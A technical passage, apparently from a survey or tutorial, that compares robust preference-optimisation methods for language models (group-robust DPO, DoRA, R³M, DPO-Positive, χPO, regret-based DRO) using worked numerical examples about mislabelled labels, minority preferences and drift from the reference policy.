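An adversary that can only reweight groups cannot single out one bad pair. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest average loss of any group, where a group may be a country, a type of user or a subject. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.)

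Suppose that pairs A, B and C come from pupils and that D and E come from parents. The average losses are 0.47 and 2.0, so the worst-group loss is 2.0. Pairs D and E each get a weight of 0.5 and the pupils' pairs get none. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too conservative, and offer a mixture of the average and the worst group. With a share $\omega$ on the worst group, the mixture is

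$$(1-\omega)\,\bar L + \omega \max_g L_g \;=\; \bar L + \omega\,\big(\max_g L_g - \bar L\big),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$ and $\bar L$ is the average over groups, here weighted by size. The penalty is the gap between the worst group and the average, and it has a kink where two groups tie for the worst. With $\omega = 0.5$, the objective is 1.54. The parents' pairs get a weight of 0.35 each and the pupils' pairs 0.10 each.

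Computing every group's loss at every step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. With $N$ pairs in total and $N_g$ in group $g$, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, then draw one of its pairs and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the group weights to sum to one.
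3. Update the policy with the pair's gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for small groups being drawn less often. If the two groups start with equal weights and keep average losses of 0.47 and 2.0, then with $\eta = 0.01$ the parents' weight rises from 0.50 to about 0.82 in 100 steps. The weights depend on accumulated losses, so one outlier hardly changes them. Drawing pair E once instead of pair D raises the parents' weight by at most 5%.

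When the groups' preferences conflict, the result depends on whether the policy can distinguish the groups. In the homework example, 90% of pupils and 20% of parents prefer the quick answer. A policy that cannot distinguish them learns one margin $m$ in favour of the quick answer. The pupils' expected loss is then $\varphi(m) + 0.1m$ and the parents' is $\varphi(m) + 0.8m$. Parents have the higher loss when $m$ is positive, and pupils when it is negative. Moving $m$ away from zero in either direction raises the higher of the two losses, so the best margin is zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.69.

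The mixed loss has a milder effect. When pupils make up 80% of the annotators, its slope at a margin just above zero is $0.24 + 0.56\,\omega - 0.5$. This slope is no longer negative once $\omega$ reaches about 0.46, so the best margin is then zero, where the loss has its kink. At $\omega = 0.2$ the best margin is 0.61, compared with 1.15 for ordinary DPO.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid the conflict by adding the group's name to the prompt. The policy can then learn a margin of 2.20 for pupils and −1.39 for parents, with losses of 0.33 and 0.50. The worst-group objective now only affects how much weight each group gets in training, and no longer forces a compromise between opposed preferences. This works in deployment only if the user's group is given or can reasonably be inferred.

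In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with survey answers from five countries, the group weights rose for the two countries where the model had done worst before preference training. They point out that their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

A group whose loss cannot be reduced can also dominate a worst-group objective. Suppose parents are evenly split on every pair, while 90% of pupils agree. The lowest achievable loss is 0.69 for parents and 0.33 for pupils. Once the pupils' loss is below 0.69, fitting their preferences better does not lower the maximum. One remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss before taking the maximum. That loss can be estimated from repeated votes or from a model trained on that group alone.

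### Discounting pairs that look unlike the target

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, keep KLDPO's exponential weights but try to stop mislabelled or noisy pairs from dominating them. Their concern is training data that mixes responses people preferred with synthetic text from other models. Their method, DoRA, has two stages:

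1. Train a small classifier to recognise the preferred responses in the dataset. If it gives a response a probability $c$ of belonging to the target distribution, then $c/(1-c)$ estimates how much more common such a response is in the target than in the other source. A constant in the denominator keeps this ratio from growing without limit. Averaging over the responses gives each pair a fixed factor $h_i$.
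2. Train the policy on $\tau \log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h_i \ell_i/\tau}\big)$, with $\tau = 1$ in all the experiments.

The factor $h$ appears in the exponent and also multiplies the pair's gradient. If $h$ is 1 for pairs A to D and 0.3 for pair E, the coefficient on pair E's gradient falls from 73% of the batch's total to 9%. If $h$ is also 1 for pair E, DoRA treats that pair the same way KLDPO does.

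DoRA's factor averages over both responses in a pair, so swapping the label leaves it unchanged if the same classifier and mixture shares apply to both. The factor can then be used to detect pairs whose text looks unlike preferred text, but it cannot be used to distinguish correct labels from flipped ones. The classifier also learns the current annotators' taste. If parents write and prefer a different style of answer, their pairs may get low factors, and training will give less weight to users the model may later have to serve. DoRA suits a developer who has a trusted sample of the target and wants to reduce the influence of synthetic text, but it is a poor fit when the target is still unknown.

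### Capping the influence of a pair

Other methods start from the opposite assumption, that a very high loss is more likely to be an error. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own offset $\delta_i$, which represents the annotator's bias or mistake on that pair. Their method, R³M, was designed for reward models and extends to DPO. It learns the offsets together with the policy and penalises their absolute values:

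$$\min_{\delta_i}\; \varphi(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

A negative offset raises both terms, so the best offset is never negative. For a positive offset, the derivative is $\lambda - \sigma(-m_i-\delta_i)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\delta_i = \max\!\Big(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m_i,\; 0\Big).$$

Write $m_\lambda$ for $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. A pair with a margin above $m_\lambda$ has no offset and keeps its ordinary DPO loss. The kink in the penalty holds its offset at exactly zero. For a pair below $m_\lambda$, the offset lifts the adjusted margin to $m_\lambda$, and substituting it back gives a loss of $\varphi(m_\lambda) + \lambda(m_\lambda - m_i)$. This is a straight line with slope $-\lambda$, so the gradient weight of any pair is

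$$\min\big(\sigma(-m_i),\, \lambda\big).$$

The offsets therefore cap the gradient weight at $\lambda$. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.65 to 0.85 in their language experiments, so the cap applies to margins below a threshold that ranges from −0.62 to −1.73. At $\lambda = 0.65$, pair E's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.65, and the other four pairs' weights don't change. The hinge from the earlier section reduces the weight of pairs with positive margins, so a developer could use both.

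The paper scales the penalty inconsistently. Its general objective averages the likelihood over $n$ pairs but sums the offsets without dividing by $n$, which would make the cap $n\lambda$. The training algorithm works pair by pair, as above, with a cap of $\lambda$. The paper proves its theoretical guarantee for the averaged objective with $\lambda = 1/n$, so the cap is 1. Since $\sigma(-m)$ never reaches 1, every offset is then zero and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that, under its assumptions, maximum likelihood tolerates a limited number of corrupted labels, but it gives no evidence that the offsets help.

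A cap gives the majority more influence when opinions differ. In the homework example, 76% of the pooled votes favour the quick answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the cap limits the dissenting votes but not the majority's, and the best margin satisfies $0.76\,\sigma(-m) = 0.24 \times 0.5$. This gives $m = 1.67$, compared with 1.15 for ordinary DPO. The larger margin is closer to the truth if the dissenting votes were mistakes, but it moves the policy further from what parents want if those votes came from parents.

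### Removing or fading high-loss pairs

Trimmed likelihood, an older method from robust statistics, drops the pairs with the highest losses and averages the rest. Without pair E, the average loss in the batch is 0.60. Training minimises over the weights as well as the policy, so it picks the most favourable subset, the reverse of a worst case. The trimmed loss has a kink wherever a pair enters or leaves the subset.

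Trimming can make an early mistake permanent, because a dropped pair has no influence on the policy, so its loss usually stays high and it stays out. At the first step, all the losses are equal and can't be used to choose which pairs to drop. Bukharin and colleagues therefore built a filtering baseline in two rounds. They trained a DPO model on all the pairs, removed those whose margins fell below a threshold, and trained a second model on the rest, which doubled the training compute. The second model beat plain DPO on summarisation but did worse on dialogue, so removing poorly fitted pairs does not always improve a dataset.

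A gradual version reverses the sign in KLDPO's exponent:

$$-\tau \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\Big), \qquad \text{with weights } q_i \propto e^{-\ell_i/\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.35, 0.26, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.02, and a pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of zero and decreases on both sides. For a pair with support $q$, the best margin is $\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ when $\tau$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. At $\tau = 2$ this is double the margin that DPO would learn, whereas KLDPO at $\tau = 2$ reduces DPO's margin by a third.

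Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, but it shares the purpose of these methods. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a defence against flipped labels. This defence needs a negative exponent, because KLDPO's positive exponent would give flipped pairs more weight. The term "distributionally robust" in a method's name therefore doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the weight of high-loss pairs. A developer can check an implementation before using it by running it on a batch like the one above and seeing whether pair E gains or loses weight.

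The share of the batch's total gradient weight that falls on pair E shows how far apart the methods are.

| Method | Share on pair E |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 84% |
| $\chi^2$, $\rho = 0.2$ | 62% |
| Worst group only | 60% |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.2$ | 55% |
| Ordinary DPO | 36% |
| R³M, $\lambda = 0.65$ | 28% |
| Reversed exponent, $\tau = 1$ | 5% |
| Trimming one pair | 0% |

### Mislabelled pairs and minority preferences

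Pair E may be a tired annotator's mistake, or it may reflect the deliberate choice of someone whose group will later make up most of the users. The loss is 3.0 in both cases. A formula that uses only the losses cannot treat them differently, so choosing a method means assuming one of the two explanations.

The next table gives the expected loss from each bet on the homework pair, assuming many votes, 76% of them for the quick answer. It covers three situations. In the first, the dissenting votes were all errors and everyone prefers the quick answer. In the second, the users match the annotators. In the third, parents become the main users and support for the quick answer falls to 34%.

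| Method | Best margin | Dissent was error | Same users | Mostly parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group only | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| R³M, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| Reversed exponent, $\tau = 2$ | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the ranking under "Dissent was error". Wrongly assuming that dissent is error also raises the loss more here than the opposite mistake. Moving from ordinary DPO to the reversed exponent lowers the loss by 0.17 if dissent was error and raises it by 0.58 if parents take over, because the logistic loss is nearly flat at large positive margins and steep at negative ones. The comparison supports caution on this pair, though a dataset in which most disagreements are plain mistakes could still justify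 a cap.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that in some regions of a task, rewards change too abruptly for a network to learn well, and that R³M can treat data from those regions as outliers. Learning then improves elsewhere but not in those regions. This tradeoff is reasonable if deployment resembles the training data, but if users move into those regions, they will be relying on the policy where it is weakest.

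One of their simulated types of noise can be hard to distinguish from a real preference. In robot-control tasks, a "myopic" annotator compares two stretches of movement mainly by their final moments. The researchers count the resulting labels as corrupted because they know the true reward, but a person who cares most about how a movement ends would give the same labels.

They also found that R³M gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarisation pairs in two real datasets. Anthropic's Claude 3 agreed with the annotators less often on these pairs than on the others. This could mean that the labels were errors, or that they expressed a minority taste and Claude 3 shared the majority's. Its disagreement is good evidence of a labelling error when a summary misstates a fact, but poor evidence when some readers find the summary too blunt.

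The most direct way to test whether a high-loss label is a mistake is to show the pair to three more people from the original annotator's group. If 10% of the group agrees with the label, the chance that at least two of the three support it is 3%. If 80% agrees, the chance is 90%. About a thousand votes are therefore enough to estimate fairly how many labels are mistakes among a few hundred high-loss pairs. The new annotators must come from the same group, because a majority of pupils could outvote a parent's label even if every parent agreed with it.

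Records of who labelled what can help without any new votes. Careless errors should be scattered over subjects, while a different preference should recur on related pairs. If an annotator slips at random 10% of the time, about 10 of their 100 labels will be wrong, give or take 3. An annotator who contradicts the policy 40 times, nearly always on whether to explain the working, probably wants something different. (A misread instruction can leave the same pattern, so it is worth asking the annotator.)

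One way to check whether labels are errors is to train a model on half of them and see whether it predicts the other half, on the theory that errors are unpredictable. This test has to use all the labels of a particular annotator or subject, whatever their losses. It fails on the flagged pairs alone because every flagged label contradicts the policy, so a model that reverses the policy's ranking will predict them all, even if each one is a random error.

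If most high-loss pairs are labelling errors, correcting their labels is better than capping their weight, though a cap can handle the pairs that nobody has checked. If most come from a group that the developer can identify, group weights protect that group without giving every error in the batch the same extra weight. The two methods can be combined by capping the weight of each pair within a group and minimising the largest average loss across groups. This limits a mistaken label's effect on its group's average, while a minority with consistent preferences still influences training as long as someone has recorded it as a group.

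## Staying close to the reference policy

How far the policy moves from the reference policy depends on both the margin and $\beta$, so limiting the margin alone does not limit the movement. With the hinge at radius 0.1, the best margin of 2.20 allows a log-ratio gap of 22 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 4.4 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. A gap of 22 nats multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by 3.6 billion, while a gap of 4.4 nats multiplies them by 81.

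A developer who wants a gap of at most 4.4 nats can raise $\beta$ to 0.5, or keep $\beta = 0.1$ and raise the radius to 0.39. Both choices give the same odds for a pair with a one-sided label, but they differ when votes are divided. On a pair with 80% support, the larger $\beta$ still allows a gap of 1.9 nats, while the larger radius leaves the pair at the reference policy's odds. Raising $\beta$ therefore reduces movement but keeps more of the information in the labels.

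### How both responses can lose probability

Even a small gap fixes only the difference between the two log-ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2.20 if the preferred response's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 22 nats. It is also 2.20 if they fall by 10 and 32 nats respectively. The DPO loss, the hinge and the absolute-value penalty are the same in both cases, but in the second the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely than before. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

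Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show how this can happen in a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently from the same probability distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words that start out equally likely. The preferred response is "The notice period is two months" and the rejected one is "The notice period is two weeks". The five shared words cancel in the margin, so DPO only raises the score of "months" and lowers that of "weeks". With $\beta = 0.1$, the result is as follows.

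| Margin | DPO loss | Preferred sentence, relative to its starting probability | Probability of writing "months" six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00001 | 73% |
| 2.20 | 0.11 | about $10^{-18}$ | 99.9% |

The preferred sentence becomes more likely at first, but it contains "months" only once. A sentence that repeats "months" gets six times the boost and soon takes nearly all the probability.

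A real language model can learn to raise "months" only after "two", so it won't necessarily fail this badly. But its responses also share parameters, and the loss does not discourage this failure. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever all the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any nonzero probability. In the bag-of-words model, the preferred response degrades faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs can leave more distinct pairs underfitted.

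Displacement is not always harmful. If both responses are poor, a good policy should generate both less often, but the loss does not control which responses replace them. Plotting the two log-ratios separately during training reveals displacement, which a plot of the margin does not show.

### A hinge on the preferred response

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), penalises the preferred response for falling below its reference probability. It subtracts a hinge from the margin inside the DPO loss:

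$$\varphi\!\left(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\right).$$

While the preferred response is at or above its reference probability, this loss is the same as DPO's. Below that point, the preferred response's log-ratio is weighted by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, a step in this region that lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1 nat reduces the loss only if it lowers the rejected response's by more than 6 nats, compared with more than 1 nat under DPO.

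In the notice-period example, DPO's path reaches the kink at a margin of 0.31, where the preferred sentence has returned to its starting probability. With $\lambda = 5$, going further along that path raises the loss. Past the kink, the penalty's gradient also raises the probabilities of the other five words in the preferred sentence, so training can leave the path and make the whole sentence more likely.

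The hinge in DPO-Positive does not limit how far the rejected response's probability can fall, so there is still no finite optimal margin when every label for a pair favours the same response. DPO-Positive therefore gives no protection if users later prefer the rejected response. A developer worried about both displacement and preference shift could add a penalty on the margin. The hinge also penalises the model for making the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference policy, which may be a mistake when annotators chose the better of two bad answers.

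### Supervised loss as a defence against wrong rewards

Many developers add a supervised loss, $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a term of this kind from a worst case over reward functions. The policy is trained to improve on a baseline, here the reference policy, while an adversary chooses the reward function and incurs a penalty if it fits the preference pairs badly.

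For a fixed reward $r$, the derivation of DPO gives the best policy $\pi_r$. Substituting this policy into the KL-regularised objective, and subtracting the reference policy's own average reward, gives the largest improvement that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

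The adversary therefore prefers a reward whose best policy is close to the reference policy. Adding the cost of fitting the pairs badly gives

$$\text{DPO loss} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi] + \text{constant}.$$

The second term is a supervised loss on text from the reference policy. If the baseline is instead the distribution of preferred responses, the same steps give the usual supervised loss on those responses. Fisch and colleagues independently derive the version that uses the reference policy and call it pessimistic DPO.

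The choice of baseline affects the margin. Fisch and colleagues analyse a pair of responses that both come from the reference policy, so both enter the supervised term. If the preferred response's probability is fixed, the best margin is $\log(\beta/\gamma - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.1\beta$ this is 2.20, the same as for a hinge with radius 0.1. Unlike the hinge, the supervised term also pushes both responses' probabilities up, which counters displacement. A supervised loss on the preferred response alone also counters displacement, but it doesn't limit the margin.

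The derivation assumes that the result is the same whether the policy or the adversary moves first. This generally requires a convex set of rewards, one in which the average of any two rewards is also in the set. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formal guarantees for DPO with a supervised loss depend on a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and that the main guarantee fails without it. This result concerns the worst case, so the supervised loss may still help in practice.

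### Measuring closeness on the policy's own responses

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the preference pairs, where the labels already show which response is preferred. Its method keeps a loss on the pairs but adds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all responses the policy might generate. To estimate this term, training samples responses from the policy at regular intervals and sums the divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities at each position. The estimate is biased but less noisy than one based on whole responses. In the notice-period example, the term would penalise the repeated "months" as soon as the policy started to generate it.

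This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the supervised term, which matters under preference shift. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its emails with a formal greeting, and training reduces this to one in a million. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is only about 0.05, because it averages over the trained policy's outputs, which almost never include formal greetings. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is about 0.49. A developer who expects some users to want the rarer style gets more protection from the supervised term. The divergence computed on the policy's own samples is better at catching new kinds of bad output.

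### Distillation from a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal gives each pair a finite target. They train a reward model on the preference data, then fit the policy's margin to the reward gap:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m\big)^2,$$

with $m$ measured in favour of the first response. The reward gaps are finite, so no margin goes to infinity, and the pairs need no labels at this stage.

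The squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues uses the same target margin for every pair, so its targets can contradict each other. If C beats B and B beats A, each by a margin of 1, then C leads A by 2. Adding a label that says C beats A should strengthen this ranking, but its target is also 1, so the best fit reduces C's lead over A to 1.33. Using reward gaps as targets avoids the problem, because the gap between C and A equals the sum of the other two.

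One reward model may have learned the wrong lesson, so Fisch and colleagues also use a family of them. For each batch, they take the reward model that best matches the policy's current margins, and add a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\min_i\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)-m\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The formula is presented as a relaxed form of the worst case over the family of reward models, but the link between the two also requires the family to be convex. Suppose the reference policy is indifferent between two answers, one reward model favours the first by 1 point, and the other favours the second by 1 point. The policy with the best worst case stays indifferent, but the formula draws the policy towards one of the two models. A family that included the average of the two models would avoid this.

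The experiments used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The researchers trained a reward model as the true judge, and it preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs in which one was clearly longer. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They also trained a family of five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

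When longer summaries won at most half of the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and the squared loss, and distilling from the family of reward models generally did best. Distilling from a single reward model did best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time. Pessimistic DPO, which has the penalty but no distillation, did no better than the distillation methods. On a dialogue dataset with no added bias, responses from the family-trained policy beat the starting model's 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. When the two were compared directly, the family-trained policy won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%.

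The family of reward models worked when its members disagreed about the feature that had shifted. On training sets that favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one with the opposite bias. The researchers knew that length was the problem and built the family around it. A family made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. A developer therefore has to guess which features are unreliable before building the family.

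Distillation without the second term also allows displacement, since it fixes only the difference between two log-ratios. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as RLHF, but only if the training data cover every possible response.

### Chi-squared penalties and coverage

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it grows too slowly on responses that the data hardly cover. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million times, and the reward model, which was not trained on it, overestimates its reward by 1.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-regularised policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million, and produces it 55% of the time. The KL divergence of this policy from the reference is only 6.9.

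Huang and colleagues measure the danger with a coverage coefficient,

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the reference policy and about 300,000 in this example. It equals one plus the average squared relative change in probability under the reference policy. Penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is half of that average, therefore penalises poor coverage directly.

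Their method, $\chi$PO, uses the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences together. Write $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability ratio. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives $r = \beta(z + \log z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where DPO has $r = \beta\log z$. The only change to DPO is therefore to replace the logarithm with the link function

$$\psi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad m = \beta\big[\psi(z_w) - \psi(z_l)\big].$$

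For the overestimated response, $\psi(z)$ is about 15, so $z$ is about 12.5. The policy generates it 12.5 times in a million instead of 55% of the time.

Huang and colleagues' main result is a guarantee on how many preference pairs $\chi$PO needs. For methods without this kind of caution, including DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. For $\chi$PO, the number needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. $\chi$PO is therefore competitive with the best policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve it for arbitrary preferences, such as those in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

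$\chi$PO restricts good responses too. Even if the reward of 1.4 had been correct, the trained policy would have produced that response only 12.5 times in a million. The restriction is severe for long text because probability ratios multiply across tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2.20 allows a ratio of only about 20 if the rejected response keeps its probability. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.015 nats per token, compared with 0.11 under DPO. A value of $\beta$ that works for DPO may therefore be far too strict for $\chi$PO.

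The link function limits how much probability a response can gain, but not how much it can lose. When $z$ is small, $\psi(z)$ is almost the same as $\log z$, so the earlier pair in which the preferred response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 32 still has a margin of 2.20. A developer who sees displacement would need another term to keep the preferred response's probability from falling.

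### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Staying close to the reference policy is one way to handle an unreliable reward model. Another is to assume that the rewards may be wrong by a set amount and plan for the worst case. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that ordinary distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is too pessimistic because it is based only on the policy's own worst-case reward. They propose minimising the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same reward function.

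Let $\hat r_i$ be the reward model's score for response $i$ to one prompt and $\pi_i$ the policy's probability of writing it. The adversary may change the scores by a total of $B$. Ordinary DRO and the regret method then maximise

$$\underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - B\max_i \pi_i}_{\text{worst-case value}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\big(\hat r_i - B\pi_i\big)}_{\text{worst-case regret, sign reversed, plus a constant}}.$$

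Under ordinary DRO, the adversary lowers the score of the response the policy generates most often. The penalty is the same whether that response has the best score or the worst, so the policy spreads its probability across responses regardless of their ranking. Under the regret objective, the adversary instead raises the score of a high-scoring response that the policy rarely generates. The policy then spreads its probability mainly to responses that score nearly as well as the best one.

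The table below shows the best policies for three responses with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The last column assumes that the true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1.

| Objective | Probabilities | Average reward if scores are right | Average reward if the ranking is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, $B = 1$ | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Regret, $B = 1$ | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Value, $B = 3$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
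| Regret, $B = 3$ | 0.47, 0.40, 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even when its scores are wrong. If the ranking is reversed, the DRO policy earns at least as much as the regret policy. The argument for the regret policy therefore applies better to a reward model with badly scaled scores than to a shift to users with the opposite preferences.

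To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of sampled responses that score well but have low probability. The rest of the training follows GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. They use the KL divergence from the reference policy only to set the adversary's budget, not as a penalty. The budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate there.

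They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on one reward model and evaluated it with a separate one. The table shows each method's highest average improvement on the second reward model during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, smooth maximum and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm | 1.20 |
| Regret, hard maximum | 1.17 |
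| Ordinary DRO | 0.79 |

Ordinary DRO peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the best regret method (33.3 against 32.5), so DRO's lower score does not come from staying closer to the reference. But the regret objective with a hard maximum did worse than plain GRPO, so the gain also depends on the other two design choices. The researchers tuned the settings with the stronger reward model, which gave them information a developer may lack. They left the KL divergence out of the training loss, so the experiment does not compare regret with an ordinary KL penalty.

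### When DPO matches the KL-regularised objective

*Soft Preference Optimization* gives the usual conditions under which DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the dataset is unlimited, and the policy can set the probability of every response separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that a further condition is necessary. With $\Delta r$ the true reward gap in favour of the preferred response, they require

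$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta} > 0.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the preferred response under the best KL-regularised policy. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 30 nats, and a reward gap of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 20 nats in favour of the preferred response, the best policy still favours the rejected response by 10 nats. But DPO trained on a one-sided label keeps raising the log-odds of the preferred response.

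This difference comes from the one-sided label. With enough votes on the pair, the best DPO margin is $\Delta r$, which gives the same policy as the KL-regularised objective even when the condition fails. If every vote agrees, DPO has no finite best margin even when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of the left side. Their condition tests whether the KL-regularised policy would generate the preferred response more often than the rejected one, which is useful to know about a reference policy.

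They found that 45.5% of pairs failed the test for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the average reward correction, $\Delta r/\beta$, was only 0.20. This implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which annotators would split 50.5 to 49.5 under the Bradley–Terry model. The scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the true failure rate could be lower. Every extra word also lowers a response's probability, so length affects the log-odds, and a failed test does not always mean that the reference policy is wrong about quality.

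### When the reference policy is poor

Staying close to the reference policy protects its strengths and its mistakes alike. Suppose that on questions about tenancy law, the reference policy writes a wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one. A margin of 2.20 at $\beta = 0.5$ improves the odds of the right answer by a factor of 81, so the policy still writes the wrong answer about 12 times as often. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same margin would easily reverse the odds, but it would also allow larger harmful changes elsewhere. (Varying $\beta$ between pairs is one way to soften this trade-off.)

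DPO can also stall before it corrects a bad reference policy. If the reference favours the rejected response by 47 nats, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ reaches 4.7 when the two responses become equally likely under the trained policy. The gradient weight is then only 0.009, so training has nearly stopped.

Yang and colleagues tested this by deliberately weakening the reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts a positive offset from each margin so that training pushes the pair further apart. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, corrected for response length.

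| Share of data used to damage the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better from a damaged reference policy, but also fell well below the 34.0% it reached from the undamaged one with the same automated judge. Larger shares also left fewer pairs for preference training, which may explain part of the decline. CPO's offset works against the margin penalties from earlier sections. It helps when the labels are right and the reference is wrong, but would increase the policy's errors if the labels no longer matched users' preferences.

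When deployment prompts differ from the training prompts, even a policy that has not moved at all can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues use a bound that shows why. For any $c > 0$,

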